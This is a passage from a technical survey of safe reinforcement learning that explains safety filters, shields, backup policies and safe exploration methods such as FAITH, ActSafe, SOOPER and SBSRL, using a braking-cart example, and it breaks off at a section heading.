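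This explains why the simple filter in the cart test by Zhang and colleagues violated the limit in every run at $\alpha = 3$ and was far too cautious at $\alpha = 0.5$. The highest speed from which the cart can still stop in time is $\sqrt{2(1-p)}$, and no straight line through the limit follows that curve.

### Fitting the missing part of the dynamics

A barrier filter needs a model to predict $b(s')$ for each candidate action. The prediction is easiest to use when the dynamics are *control-affine*, meaning the next state has the form $f(s) + g(s)\,a$. Doubling the action then doubles its effect, as on the cart, and the filter can usually find the smallest correction in well under a millisecond.

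*Certifiable Safe Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with Control-Affine Dynamics Approximation* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) starts with a rough control-affine model and learns an adjustment to it from recorded transitions. The adjustment is also control-affine, so the combined model is too. On a cart that balances a pole, correcting an action took 0.38 milliseconds with this model and 2.51 milliseconds with an alternative that wasn't control-affine.

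The fitted model is never exact, so the filter adds a safety margin $S$:

$$b(s') \ge \rho\, b(s) + S .$$

After each step, the program compares the predicted value of the barrier condition with the actual value. It then uses a technique called adaptive conformal prediction, which sets $S$ to a high quantile of the recent errors. If nearly all of those errors were below 0.03 and the model predicts that an action would satisfy the condition by only 0.02, the filter rejects the action.

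In simulation, adding the margin made far more experiments safe, meaning that no training run left the safe set. In 100 experiments with the pole-balancing cart, whose model started with the wrong masses and pole length, the number of safe experiments rose from 19 to 100. For a quadrotor with the wrong mass and an unmodelled wind, it rose from 0 to 98. The violations without the margin were small, as is typical when a filter keeps the system close to a boundary that is slightly misplaced.

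Zhou and colleagues aimed for a 2% probability of violating the barrier condition at a single step, which does not imply that 98% of whole runs will be safe. The experimental rates are therefore stronger evidence than the theorem. The method also started from a reasonable model in both cases. Collecting data without such a model is a problem of safe exploration.

### Learned values and simulated rollouts

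A filter that uses a learned safety value needs no dynamics model at run time. It passes an action if the critic's prediction of peak harm, $Q_h(s,a)$, is at most zero, or at most a slightly negative threshold for extra caution. The filter still depends on the dynamics indirectly, because the critic learns from training transitions, which usually come from a simulator. Any error in the critic directly affects the filter's decisions, including the error from discounting, which makes states look safe when a violation is already unavoidable.

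A *rollout filter* checks the critic's estimate by simulating the proposed action, followed by the backup policy for a fixed number of steps. If the simulated machine violates no constraint and reaches a state known to be safe forever, the filter allows the action. Otherwise, the backup policy takes over. For the cart, any state at rest inside the limits can serve as the end point. From $p = 0.6$ and speed 0.8, a rollout that begins with coasting ends at $p = 1.04$, outside the limits, so the filter brakes.

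If the simulation is accurate, a poor backup policy makes this filter reject more actions than necessary but doesn't make it unsafe. For example, a backup policy that brakes too gently fails in some rollouts where a better one would have stayed safe, so the filter rejects those actions. Every action it passes still comes with a complete plan for staying safe.

In *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning*, Yun, Li and Azizan (2026) use this property to avoid computing the feasible set. They prove safety only for a small region around a resting point or steady motion, and a simple linear controller keeps the machine inside it. They train a backup policy to reach that region quickly without violating a constraint. A run that gets there in $N$ steps has a value of $\beta^N$, with $\beta$ below 1, and a run that fails has a value of zero. Their filter also calculates how changing the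 current action would shift the simulated rollout, so it can correct the action slightly instead of handing control to the backup policy.

In a test of the method, a simulated quadrotor had to fly a vertical loop whose top lay above a permitted ceiling. The learned backup policy could recover from 84% of the relevant states, compared with 60% for a hand-designed one. Near the ceiling, the figures were 69.3% and 35.5%. With either policy, the method was safe in all 10,000 test runs, but the position error was 0.59 metres with the learned policy and 1.34 metres with the hand-designed one. A barrier filter was just as safe but had an error of 3.71 metres, because its barrier condition could restrict only the thrust and made no use of the quadrotor's ability to tilt.

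The guarantee requires a known, deterministic, control-affine model or a simulator that supplies derivatives. Yun and colleagues say that formal guarantees are generally impossible without prior knowledge of the dynamics. For a machine with unknown dynamics, the rollout therefore proves safety only in the simulator.

### Shields on a finite model

When there are finitely many states and actions, a filter can look up its decisions in a table. Such filters are often called *shields*. An algorithm computes the feasible set by starting with all safe states and repeatedly removing any state in which every action might lead out of the remaining set, until there are no more such states.

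The shield in *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning* (Jin, Krasowski and Vanneaux, 2025) allows an action only if all its possible next states lie in the domain of a given safety controller. This check requires the set of possible transitions but not their probabilities. A one-in-a-billion transition therefore counts as much as a common one, so this kind of shield can be extremely cautious.

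Goodall and Belardinelli (2026), in *RECREG*, use probabilities instead. Their shield passes an action if the chance of ever reaching an unsafe state, with the backup policy in control afterwards, is below a threshold $\epsilon_t$. The thresholds over a run add up to the permitted risk. The method works in three modes, depending on what the designer knows:

| Mode | Where the risk estimate comes from | When the shield is reliable |
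|---|---|---|
| Exact | known transition probabilities | from the first step |
| Model-based | probabilities estimated by counting transitions | after enough visits to every state-action pair |
| Model-free | a safety critic learned directly | once the critic has converged |

The number of visits required is enormous. For each state-action pair, it grows in proportion to

$$\Big(\frac{H}{\epsilon'}\Big)^2 |S| \,\log\frac{|A||S|}{\delta},$$

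where $H$ is the number of steps within which danger shows itself, $\epsilon'$ the tolerated error in the risk, $|S|$ and $|A|$ the numbers of states and actions, and $\delta$ the chance that the guarantee fails. With 100 states, 4 actions, $H = 10$, $\epsilon' = 0.01$ and $\delta = 0.05$, the expression is about 900 million. The visits must also include the dangerous actions, which the shield is supposed to prevent. The guarantee for the model-based mode therefore describes an agent that has already done its dangerous learning.

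In practice, far less data was enough. On small grid worlds and games, with ten random seeds each, the two learning modes reached the required safety probability in almost all cases. Most exceptions were in the larger state spaces.

Shields can also enforce rules that depend on past events. In one test on the video game Seaquest, a submarine had to surface within 30 steps of picking up a diver. The current image does not show whether the deadline has passed, so in the finite version of the method, the designer adds a counter to the state.

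### Training the task policy through a perfect filter

Oh and colleagues prove that an ideal safety filter lowers the return no more than the safety requirement itself does, even though the filter blocks some actions that would have earned reward.

Let $A_{\text{safe}}(s)$ be the set of actions after which every possible next state lies in the feasible set. A filter $\phi$ is *perfect*, or least restrictive, if it meets two conditions in every feasible state:

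1. The action $\phi(s,a)$ is in $A_{\text{safe}}(s)$ for every proposal $a$.
2. If $a$ is already in $A_{\text{safe}}(s)$, then $\phi(s,a) = a$.

The second condition limits only when the filter may intervene. Once it intervenes, it may choose any safe action. A filter that always replaces unsafe actions with full braking is therefore perfect in this sense, and so is one that makes the smallest change.

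The agent trains with the filter on, as if the filter were part of the system it controls. The theorem has three parts. First, every training run that starts in the feasible set stays there, whatever actions the task policy proposes. Second, any learning algorithm that converges on ordinary problems also converges on the filtered problem, provided its usual conditions on exploration and step sizes still hold. Third, if the learned policy's return is within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible in the filtered problem, then the policy and filter together achieve a return within $\varepsilon$ of the best safe policy's.

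The third part follows from comparing two Bellman equations. In the filtered problem, the best value satisfies

$$V(s) = \max_{a}\Big\{ r\big(s,\phi(s,a)\big) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}\big[V(s')\big] \Big\},$$

where $s'$ follows from the filtered action. As $a$ runs through all actions, $\phi(s,a)$ runs through exactly the safe ones. The maximum is therefore the same as

$$\max_{a \in A_{\text{safe}}(s)}\Big\{ r(s,a) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}\big[V(s')\big] \Big\},$$

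which defines the best safe policy. Both equations are contractions, so each has only one solution, and the two solutions agree. On the cart at $p = 0.6$ and speed 0.8, the proposals from −1 to 1 produce the executed actions from −1 to −0.5. The agent can still choose the best of these.

Zhang and colleagues' cart test supports the theorem. A task policy trained through a filter built on the exact feasible set scored −219.40, only 0.03 below the best safe controller.

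Oh and colleagues conclude that the supposed trade-off between safety and performance is not inherent. Their conclusion holds only for the loss that a filter might add. The cart also loses return because it stops at the limit instead of driving on to its target, and no filter can recover that loss.

The assumptions are also demanding. The filter must use the largest feasible set. If it is designed for half the real braking force, the set shrinks, and the agent learns the best policy within the smaller set. If it is designed for more than the real force, it passes actions that lead to violations. Every run must start in a feasible state. The dynamics must stay fixed, so the theorem no longer applies once the brakes wear. The theorem concerns the best policy in the filtered problem, so it does not guarantee that a neural network will find that policy or limit how long the search might take.

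### The Safety Gymnasium trial

Oh and colleagues tested the idea on two simulated tasks with a car-like robot. In one, the robot drove to a goal past four pillars. In the other, it earned reward for driving fast along a circle inside a square wall. Touching a pillar or crossing the wall counted as a violation.

The robot's observations had 72 and 40 dimensions. Computing the feasible set exactly is impractical above about six dimensions, so the researchers learned a backup policy and a safety value from simulated transitions. They used these to build two filters. One relied only on the learned safety value, while the other simulated up to 100 steps of the backup policy and required the robot to nearly stop.

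They trained a task policy through each filter, with five random seeds. For comparison, they trained the same algorithm without a filter, ending each run at the first violation, and also trained CPO. All four methods had a budget of 100,000 steps for the goal task and 150,000 for the circle task.

The rollout filter had no violations in either task. The value filter had some, though fewer than the two methods without a filter. Its acceptance threshold was tuned for the highest return and fewest violations, so this count is somewhat biased in its favor. The filtered policies ended up earning at least as much as the others. On the circle task, the policy with the rollout filter learned clearly faster and earned a higher return, probably because the robot no longer wasted runs by hitting the wall.

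These tasks hardly test the theorem's claim about return. The circle lies inside the wall, and the shortest path to the goal often avoids the pillars, so the agent loses little reward by obeying the constraints. The trial is better evidence that a filter can prevent violations without slowing learning.

The count of zero violations also covers only the training of the task policy. The backup policy had already trained for two million steps, between 13 and 20 times as many as the task policy, and the researchers do not report the violations in that phase. Those violations do not matter in a simulator, but on a real robot the crashes would simply have happened earlier, while the backup policy was training. One filter can serve many task policies, but the violations from training it still need to be counted.

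### FAITH step by step

Zhang and colleagues' method, FAITH, learns every part of the system from transitions. It trains four neural networks together:

1. The task policy proposes an action, the filter corrects it, and the machine executes the result. The algorithm stores the transition. In some runs the backup policy acts instead.
2. The safety critic and the backup policy learn from the stored transitions, using the updates described earlier.
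3. The filter learns to make small corrections that the critic accepts.
4. The task policy learns from its own filtered runs, using PPO and the task reward alone.

The filter is a *feedforward* network, which calculates its correction in a single pass instead of searching for it. For a proposed action $a$ and a corrected action $a'$, training minimizes the average of

$$\lVert a' - a\rVert^2 + \lambda \max\big(0,\; Q_h(s,a') + \delta\big).$$

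The first term keeps the correction small. The second penalizes actions whose predicted peak harm is above $-\delta$, where $\delta$ is a safety margin. The weight $\lambda$ starts low and rises to a large value during training. The algorithm also trains the filter on random proposals, so it can correct actions the current task policy would not suggest.

This is again a fixed penalty whose size must be chosen. If the proposal at $p = 0.6$ and speed 0.8 is full acceleration, the critic is exact and $\delta = 0$, each extra unit of braking lowers the peak harm by only 0.08, so the penalty must be large for the filter to change the action enough. With $\lambda = 25$, the filter's best correction is to coast, and the cart will overshoot to 1.04. With $\lambda = 37.5$ or more, the filter brakes at 0.5, which is the correct action.

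Unlike the penalties discussed earlier, this one leaves the task policy unchanged. A larger $\lambda$ makes the filter enforce the critic's safety estimates more strictly, but it does not lower the policy's reward in states that the critic rates as safe.

In the cart test, FAITH was safe from every feasible start and had the highest return of the safe methods. It was also safe in every test run on Car-Circle, a Safety Gymnasium task similar to the circle task above, while all the competing methods had violations. Zhang and colleagues trained each method with three seeds and, for each seed, tested the safest of three late versions of the policy.

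They then changed one part at a time. The table gives the mean return and the share of safe runs, counting only feasible starts for the cart.

| Version | Cart | Car-Circle |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | −220.64, 100% | 19.20, 100% |
| Task policy not trained through the filter | −230.45, 97.52% | 8.96, 98.44% |
| New task policy trained through the finished filter | −221.09, 99.98% | 18.46, 100% |
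| Search among 1,025 actions instead of a filter network | −220.65, 100% | 18.84, 96.88% |
| A quarter of the largest penalty weight | −208.23, 0.01% | 18.98, 95.31% |
| Twice the largest penalty weight | −221.42, 100% | 17.92, 100% |

Training the task policy with the filter active had the largest effect on return. A policy trained without the filter cannot account for its corrections, and on Car-Circle its return was less than half as high. The trained filter worked almost as well with a new task policy, which supports using one filter for several tasks.

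With a quarter of the penalty weight, nearly every cart run violated the limit, and the return rose above what any safe policy can earn. Half the weight was nearly enough on both tasks. A designer can check whether the weight is too low by doubling it and seeing whether safety improves.

The search took 18 times as long as the filter network and was less safe on Car-Circle, although both used the same critic. It may have been less safe because it picks the accepted action closest to the proposal. That action lies at the edge of what the critic accepts, where small errors in the critic matter most.

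FAITH has no formal guarantee. The theorem of Oh and colleagues applies to a perfect filter, but FAITH's filter depends on a discounted, learned critic and a finite penalty.

### When no safe action exists

In an infeasible state, no action is safe, so the smallest safe correction is undefined. A program that solves for the correction at each step then returns an error or an arbitrary action when control is most needed. Designers usually add a separate rule for these states, such as full braking.

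FAITH needs no extra rule. If the critic rejects every action, the second term of the filter's objective is positive everywhere, and the filter minimizes

$$\lVert a' - a\rVert^2 + \lambda\, Q_h(s,a')$$

up to a constant. With a large $\lambda$, this is nearly the same as choosing the action with the least predicted harm. Zhang and colleagues prove that the predicted peak harm exceeds the minimum by at most $D^2/\lambda$, where $D$ is the greatest distance between two actions. For the cart $D = 2$, so a weight of 400 guarantees a gap of at most 0.01.

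From $p = 0.8$ and speed 0.8, a filter with an exact critic brakes fully for any $\lambda$ of 50 or more, even if the task policy proposes full acceleration. In the tests, using a quarter of the largest weight more than doubled the mean peak harm from infeasible starts, from 0.15 to 0.33. With the same objective, the simulated humanoid fell away from a protected area after a hard push.

The bound is on predicted harm, so the critic has to be accurate in states where a violation is already certain. The harm function also has to rank violations by severity. If it measures only how far the robot enters a protected area, the filter will not distinguish a slow touch from a fast blow that reaches the same depth.

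### Repeated overrides

A safety filter that intervenes only at the last moment can keep a machine safe but leave it unable to do its task. Suppose a robot's policy learned a route to its goal before a wall blocked the way. The policy keeps steering toward the wall, and the filter stops the robot each time. Jin and colleagues describe both this outcome and rapid oscillation at the edge of the safe region.

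Training through the filter teaches the policy that driving at the wall achieves nothing, but it takes time and must happen before deployment. Jin and colleagues propose a remedy for policies already in use. Their shield checks whether the policy would propose an unsafe action within the next $N$ steps. If so, the program makes a temporary copy of the policy's value estimates, improves it using simulated steps with the shield active, and uses the improved copy to choose the next action. In their grid worlds, even short look-aheads could be enough to find the best route. The method needs a model of the surroundings and an existing safety controller.

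An imperfect filter is another reason to discourage the task policy from proposing unsafe actions. If an unsafe action sometimes gets through and earns a high reward, the policy learns to propose it more often. Goodall and Belardinelli therefore assign a value of zero to every action the shield rejects. They assume that rewards are never negative, so zero is the lowest possible value and the policy learns to propose other actions. On the cart, where all rewards are negative or zero, the same rule would give rejected actions the highest possible value, so the designer would first have to shift the rewards.

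With a perfect filter, the policy receives the same return whether it proposes an unsafe action or the safe action that would replace it. Training therefore does not discourage unsafe proposals, and the policy may come to depend on the filter completely.

### Removing the filter after training

A filter needs an estimate of the state at every step, and on a walking robot that estimate is noisy. *CBF-RL* aims to train a policy that stays safe once the filter is removed. During training, a barrier filter corrects the policy's actions, and the policy receives a penalty whenever its proposed action breaks the barrier condition or differs from the corrected action.

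Yang and colleagues tested this on a simulated robot that had to reach a goal among obstacles. The table shows the share of 1,000 random test layouts in which the robot succeeded.

| Used in training | With filter in the test | Without filter in the test |
|---|---|---|
| Filter and penalty | 99.0% | 92.7% |
| Filter only | 98.8% | 38.7% |
| Penalty only | not tested | 91.9% |
| Neither | not tested | 51.4% |

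A policy trained with only the filter did worse once the filter was removed than a policy trained without one. Adding the penalty largely prevented this dependence on the filter. Without a filter at test time, a policy trained with the penalty alone did about as well as one trained with both, so the penalty accounts for nearly all of the success in that setting. The combined training had a clearer advantage when the researchers added random disturbances to the motion, 91.7% against 87.6%. The filter helped mainly by preventing violations during training and speeding up learning.

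Even for the best policy, removing the filter raised the failure rate from 1.0% to 7.3%. A humanoid that Yang and colleagues trained this way avoided obstacles and climbed stairs in the real world without a filter, but they give no failure rates for these demonstrations.

Yun and colleagues found that their quadrotor policy depended even more on the filter. When they removed the filter after training, none of the test runs was safe. When they trained a policy without the filter and added the filter afterwards, every run was safe, but the tracking errors were 41% to 45% larger. If the machine can run a filter, the designer should therefore use it in both training and operation. If it can't, the designer has to test the policy without the filter, because safe runs with the filter on are almost no evidence that the policy is safe alone.

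## Exploring safely while learning the dynamics

The safety critics and filters described so far learn mostly from simulated violations. An agent that learns on a real machine, where even one crash may be unacceptable, has to stay safe before it has learned what its actions do.

### Why safe exploration needs prior knowledge

Without prior knowledge, no algorithm can guarantee zero safety violations, because the agent starts with no data to rule out dynamics under which its actions would lead to one.

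Even a thousand safe stops with a braking force of 0.5 don't rule out brakes that fail at 0.51. *Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees* (Berkenkamp, Schoellig and colleagues, 2017) points out that when the dynamics can jump like this, a slight change in the policy can lead to drastically different behavior. Experience with one action helps predict the effects of another only if the designer assumes that similar actions have similar effects.

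The missing knowledge can come from several places:

- A safe starting policy, such as standing still in the middle of the track, meets the safety requirement but may do the task badly.
- A smoothness assumption limits how fast the dynamics can change between similar states and actions. If braking strength changes by at most 0.5 per unit of distance, a strength of 0.9 in the middle of the track guarantees at least 0.7 at $p = 0.4$.
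- An offline dataset narrows down the dynamics in the situations it covers.
- A simulator with a known maximum error limits how far the real machine can depart from the simulated one.

Most methods need more than one kind of prior knowledge. Without a smoothness assumption, a dataset covers only the exact states and actions in it, and an agent that stays safe by standing still never learns how well its brakes work.

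### What ignorance of the brakes costs

Suppose the designer knows only that the cart's full braking strength lies between 0.6 and 1.0. To be certain of stopping in time, the agent has to plan for the weakest brakes in that range. At speed $v$ and braking strength $B$, the stopping distance is $v^2/(2B)$, so at speed 0.8 the cart needs 0.53 to stop if $B = 0.6$ and 0.32 if $B = 1$.

The table shows the last position at which the cart can safely start braking from speed 0.8. It also shows how long the cart takes to travel from rest in the middle to rest at $p = 1$, if it accelerates fully and then brakes at the weakest strength in the range.

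| Known braking strength | Must brake by | Travel time |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 to 1.0 | $p = 0.47$ | 2.31 |
| 0.9 to 1.0 | $p = 0.64$ | 2.05 |
| exactly 1.0 | $p = 0.68$ | 2.00 |

If the real braking strength is 1.0, not knowing this makes the trip about 15% longer. A single braking test can recover most of the lost time. Suppose each speed reading is off by at most 0.005, and the cart brakes fully for one time step of 0.1. If the measured speed drops by 0.10, the true drop is at least 0.09, so the braking strength is at least 0.9.

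The agent has to choose where to run the test. In the middle of the track at speed 0.8, even the weakest brakes would stop the cart at 0.53. At $p = 0.6$ and the same speed, they would not stop it until 1.13.

The guarantee holds only if the brakes' true strength is within the assumed range. If wet brakes deliver only 0.5, a cart that starts braking at 0.47 ends up at 1.11. Testing in the middle is also enough only if the brakes work equally well everywhere. If the track might be slippery near the edge, the agent has to move outward in stages, testing only where it is already sure it can stop.

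### Optimistic about reward, pessimistic about safety

For most machines, the unknown is a whole function rather than one number. The counterpart of the range from 0.6 to 1.0 is then a *confidence set*, which contains all the dynamics that are still plausible after $n$ training runs:

$$\mathcal F_n = \big\{ f : |f(s,a) - \mu_n(s,a)| \le \beta_n\,\sigma_n(s,a) \ \text{ for all } s, a \big\}.$$

Here $\mu_n$ is the model's prediction of the next state and $\sigma_n$ its uncertainty about that prediction. The factor $\beta_n$ is large enough for the set to contain the true dynamics with high probability.

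A *Gaussian process*, a statistical model that predicts from nearby data, provides both $\mu_n$ and $\sigma_n$, and its uncertainty grows with distance from the data. For larger problems, researchers usually train several neural networks, called an *ensemble*, on the same data and use the spread of their predictions as $\sigma_n$.

The agent treats safety pessimistically. It may run a policy $\pi$ only if the policy meets the cost budget $d$ under the worst plausible dynamics:

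$$\max_{f \in \mathcal F_n} J_c(\pi, f) \le d,$$

where $J_c(\pi, f)$ is the policy's expected cost under the dynamics $f$. As data accumulate, the confidence set shrinks and more policies pass.

The agent can be optimistic about reward and assume the most favorable plausible dynamics, because it will either earn the reward it expects or collect data that correct the assumption. The same optimism about safety would be reckless, because the agent might discover its error only by crashing. A cart that plans for brakes of strength 1.0 starts braking at 0.68, and stops at 1.21 if their real strength is 0.6.

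An agent that seeks reward only within the known safe policies can also get stuck. If only slow driving is known to be safe, the agent will choose the best slow policy, which never brakes hard. It then collects no data about hard braking, so it never learns whether fast driving is safe. A safe explorer needs a reason to collect such data even when doing so brings no immediate reward.

### Growing a safe region around a goal

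Berkenkamp and colleagues turned these ideas into an algorithm for keeping a machine near a goal state. The algorithm starts with a rough model of the dynamics and a policy that works close to the goal, then gradually enlarges the region in which the machine can operate safely.

The algorithm defines that region with a *Lyapunov function* $W$, which is zero at the goal and positive everywhere else. For many mechanical systems, energy is a good candidate. If $W$ decreases at every step from every state where $W \le c$, the machine stays in that region and eventually reaches the goal. Since the dynamics are uncertain, the algorithm requires even the highest plausible value of $W(s')$ to be lower than $W(s)$. It checks this on a grid of states and uses the smoothness assumption to cover the states in between, which requires $W$ to decrease by an extra margin proportional to the grid spacing.

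Each round has four steps:

1. The algorithm improves the policy and computes the largest region in which $W$ is certain to decrease.
2. It lists the state-action pairs whose next state lies in that region under all plausible dynamics.
3. It tries the pair about which the model is most uncertain, with the current policy as a backup.
4. It updates the model with the result.

Berkenkamp and colleagues prove that, with high probability, no trial takes the agent out of the true safe region. They also prove that, after a finite number of trials, the agent can safely try every state-action pair that it could have certified as safe with near-exact knowledge of the dynamics inside that region. The proof assumes that the agent can reach any state in the region.

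They tested a practical version on a simulated pendulum that had to stay upright. The initial model of the pendulum had too low a mass and no friction. After 50 measurements, the safe region was much larger, and the pendulum had never fallen. For this test, they replaced the theoretical $\beta_n$ with 2, which gives high confidence for each state separately but not for all states at once.

The grid limits the method to small systems. With 100 grid points per state variable, a pendulum with two variables needs 10,000 points and a robot with six needs $10^{12}$. The algorithm also has to put the machine in a chosen state for each trial. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As et al., 2026) objects that this amounts to a manual reset at every time step.

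### ActSafe: exploring within a set of safe policies

*ACTSAFE* (As, Sukhija and colleagues, 2024) replaced the region of safe states with a set of safe policies, which doesn't require a grid. Its algorithm, ActSafe, starts from at least one policy known to meet the cost budget. It adds a new policy when the worst-case cost of a policy already in the set, plus an allowance for the difference between the two policies, is within the budget.

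Training has two phases. In the first, the agent ignores the task and runs whichever safe policy passes through the most uncertain states. In the second, it looks for the safe policy with the highest return.

With high probability, every policy the agent runs stays within the budget, and the final one is within $\epsilon$ of the best policy the agent could reach by gradually extending the safe set. The number of runs the proof requires grows at least in proportion to $T^6/\epsilon^2$, where $T$ is the number of steps per run. Doubling the length of a run therefore multiplies the number of runs required by 64 or more, so the theorem is a poor guide to how much data a real project needs.

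On two small simulated tasks, swinging up a pendulum and balancing a pole on a cart, ActSafe with a Gaussian process had no safety costs during exploration. A version that planned with the model's mean prediction was unsafe, although its final return was higher. The rest of the algorithm was the same, so this comparison isolates the effect of pessimism well.

ActSafe also learned navigation tasks from camera images, using an ensemble of neural networks. Untrained networks can't predict danger usefully, so the first 200,000 steps of data were collected without regard to safety. Afterwards, ActSafe violated the cost limit far less than the competing methods, though it earned slightly less reward than one of them. The 200,000 steps were less than 5% of the data, but at 1,000 steps per run they amount to 200 unprotected runs. On a real robot, the operator would need some other way to keep those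 runs safe.

### SOOPER: falling back on a cautious policy

In its first phase, ActSafe uses runs on the real system only to explore, regardless of how well the agent performs the task. SOOPER, an algorithm that Wendl and colleagues published in January 2026, explores and learns the task at the same time. It needs a cautious policy from the start, called the *prior policy*, which the designer can train in a simulator or on recorded data.

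At each step, the task policy proposes an action $a_t$. The agent executes it only if

$$\sum_{k<t} \gamma^k c_k + \gamma^t\, \bar Q_c(s_t, a_t) < d .$$

The sum is the discounted cost so far in this run. The term $\bar Q_c(s_t,a_t)$ is a pessimistic estimate of the cost of taking the proposed action and then following the prior policy. If the total reaches the budget $d$, the prior policy chooses the action instead.

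Suppose the budget is 25, the run has cost 10 so far, and $\gamma^t = 0.5$. A proposal with a pessimistic future cost of 20 brings the total to $10 + 0.5 \times 20 = 20$, so the agent executes it. A proposal with a pessimistic future cost of 35 brings the total to $10 + 0.5 \times 35 = 27.5$, so the prior policy takes over. Every accepted action leaves enough of the budget, on average, for the prior policy to finish the run.

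Finding the worst dynamics in the confidence set is too hard to do exactly. SOOPER instead uses the model's mean prediction and adds a penalty to the cost at each step, in proportion to the model's uncertainty. For the theorem to hold, the penalty factor must be

$$\lambda = \bar C\,\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\,\frac{(1+\sqrt{n_s})\,\beta_N}{\sigma},$$

where $\bar C$ is the larger of the maximum cost per step and a bound on the model's initial uncertainty, $n_s$ is the number of quantities in the state, $N$ is the number of training runs and $\sigma$ is the size of the random noise. With $\bar C = 1$, $\gamma = 0.99$, $n_s = 4$, $\beta_N = 2$ and $\sigma = 0.1$, the factor is 5,940. An uncertainty of only 0.001 at every step would then add 594 to the discounted cost, and a budget of 25 would leave the prior policy in permanent control. A usable version needs a much smaller factor. When the researchers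 varied the factor on one task, larger values made the agent meet the budget more reliably and smaller ones gave better performance.

#### Assumptions and guarantees

Wendl and colleagues make four main assumptions. The noise is Gaussian. The dynamics, rewards, costs and model uncertainty change smoothly, with known limits on how fast. The dynamics belong to a class of functions that a Gaussian process can learn, with a known bound. Finally, the prior policy meets the budget under all initially plausible dynamics, and its expected cost from every state is no higher than that of the best safe policy.

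The last assumption is hard to satisfy. A prior policy for the cart that only brakes is safe from the usual starting states. But if the cart is at rest at $p = 1.1$, this policy leaves it there and incurs a higher cost than a policy that brings it back inside the limit.

Under these assumptions, with high probability, the expected discounted cost stays within the budget in every training run. The actual cost of a run can still exceed the budget, and discounting gives late violations little weight. The tests used undiscounted costs, so they were stricter about late violations.

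Wendl and colleagues also bound the *regret*, the total return lost over $N$ training runs compared with running the best safe policy from the start. The bound grows roughly as $\sqrt N$, multiplied by a factor that depends on how complex the dynamics are. If that factor stays nearly constant, the bound on the average loss per run halves each time the number of runs quadruples. ActSafe's theorem covers only the final policy.

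The task policy trains on simulated runs in the learned model. A run ends whenever the switching rule would call the prior policy, and the agent then receives a pessimistic estimate of the return the prior policy would earn from there. The agent learns to avoid the switch when it can earn a higher return itself. It also receives a bonus for visiting uncertain states. Because safety affects training only through how a run ends, an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm can train the policy.

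When runs ended this way, the agent called the prior policy less and less often. Without these endings, it kept relying on the prior policy and had higher costs on two tasks.

#### Tests in simulation and on a race car

The main comparison covered five simulated tasks, with five random seeds each. The prior policies came from simulators whose dynamics differed from the test dynamics, for example in pole length or motor strength. SOOPER stayed within the cost budget throughout training on all five tasks. On each task, it performed at least as well as every competing method that stayed within the budget. The competitors were CRPO, SAILR (an earlier safe exploration algorithm) and a multiplier method.

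SOOPER also met the budget on every task even with random errors of up to 0.25 added to its actions, which range from −1 to 1. This noise violates the theorem's assumptions.

A good prior policy helps agents learn the task as well as stay safe. In a navigation task where the goal was half its usual size, agents whose task policy started from scratch failed to learn within 200 runs, but those that started from a policy trained on the larger goal succeeded. Using a simple braking rule as the fallback was also safe, but agents learned more slowly.

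The hardware test used a small remote-controlled race car that received 60 commands a second and had to reach a goal behind three tires. Its prior policy came from a simulator. After training on the real car, SOOPER earned roughly twice as much reward as the prior policy, and its measured cost, averaged over five seeds, stayed within the budget throughout. In a second test, the prior policy came from 25,000 recorded transitions, about ten minutes of driving, with similar results.

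The cost was the car's kinetic energy in a collision, so a gentle touch added much less to it than a crash, and the car could touch a tire and still stay within the budget. That measure suits a toy car among tires, but the result is weak evidence about tasks in which any contact is a failure.

### Testing each policy on sampled dynamics

Sampling-based safe reinforcement learning (SBSRL), which Vignola and colleagues presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, replaces SOOPER's uncertainty penalty with a more direct test. The algorithm draws $M$ random dynamics models from the confidence set and requires the policy to be safe in all of them, with a margin:

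$$J_c(\pi, f^m) \le d - \Delta \qquad \text{for } m = 1, \dots, M .$$

With enough samples, at least one will probably be close to the truth, and the margin covers the remaining difference. Suppose the cart's real braking strength is 0.6 and the weakest sampled cart's is 0.65. At speed 0.8, the sampled cart stops within 0.49 but the real one needs 0.53. A plan that is safe for the sampled cart is also safe for the real one if it leaves at least 0.04 to spare.

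The proof requires a number of samples that grows exponentially with the number of quantities in the state. For one plausible choice of constants, two quantities call for about 440 samples and four call for about 66,000. The margin is also severe. In the theorem it is

$$\Delta = \zeta\,\sqrt{n_s}\;\frac{T^2\, C_{\max}}{\sigma},$$

where $\zeta$ is the distance between the closest sample and the true dynamics, and $C_{\max}$ is the highest cost per step. With two quantities, 100 steps, a maximum cost of 1 and noise of 0.1, a margin of 1 requires a sample within 0.000007 of the truth.

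Vignola and colleagues acknowledge that the required number of samples can be large, and they used 30 in their Gaussian process experiments. The agent was safe throughout training on the pendulum and pole-balancing tasks, whereas a version that checked only the mean prediction was not. To simplify the comparison with ActSafe, they ran the main experiments with a quicker sampling procedure that the theorem does not cover. The agent also had no violations when they used the procedure that the theorem covers.

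SBSRL also explores differently from SOOPER. SOOPER uses a bonus whose size the designer has to tune, while SBSRL requires every training policy to encounter a minimum total amount of uncertainty. If the policy with the highest predicted return already meets this minimum, the requirement changes nothing. Exploration stops when no safe policy can meet it, because the agent then has little left to learn about the dynamics that matter. The designer still has to choose the minimum. On the pole-balancing and pendulum tasks, setting it too high ended exploration early, and setting it too low slowed learning.

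The final policy is nearly optimal only among those that the agent can reach through a continuous series of safe policies. For a motorcycle facing a ramp and a gap, staying put is safe and so is jumping at full speed, but every speed in between lands it in the gap. Cautious exploration will never discover the jump, because it would have to try the dangerous speeds first.

For the race car, the researchers replaced the Gaussian process with an ensemble of five neural networks, to which the theorems don't apply. They first trained the ensemble on 25,000 real transitions from a safe but slow policy. Over 75 training runs with each of three seeds, the car improved on that policy and kept its safety cost within a budget of 15, which allows light contact with the tires. A version that used only the ensemble's mean had higher safety costs.

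In simulation, SBSRL was safe in every training run and earned more reward than SOOPER from the same offline data. Andreas Krause of ETH Zurich co-authored all four papers in this line of work, beginning with the one by Berkenkamp and colleagues, so one research group made the comparisons between these methods.

### Filters that account for uncertainty

SOOPER and SBSRL limit expected cost. Two other recent methods learn the dynamics from data and use them in a safety filter that aims to prevent individual violations.

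#### Dyna-SAuR

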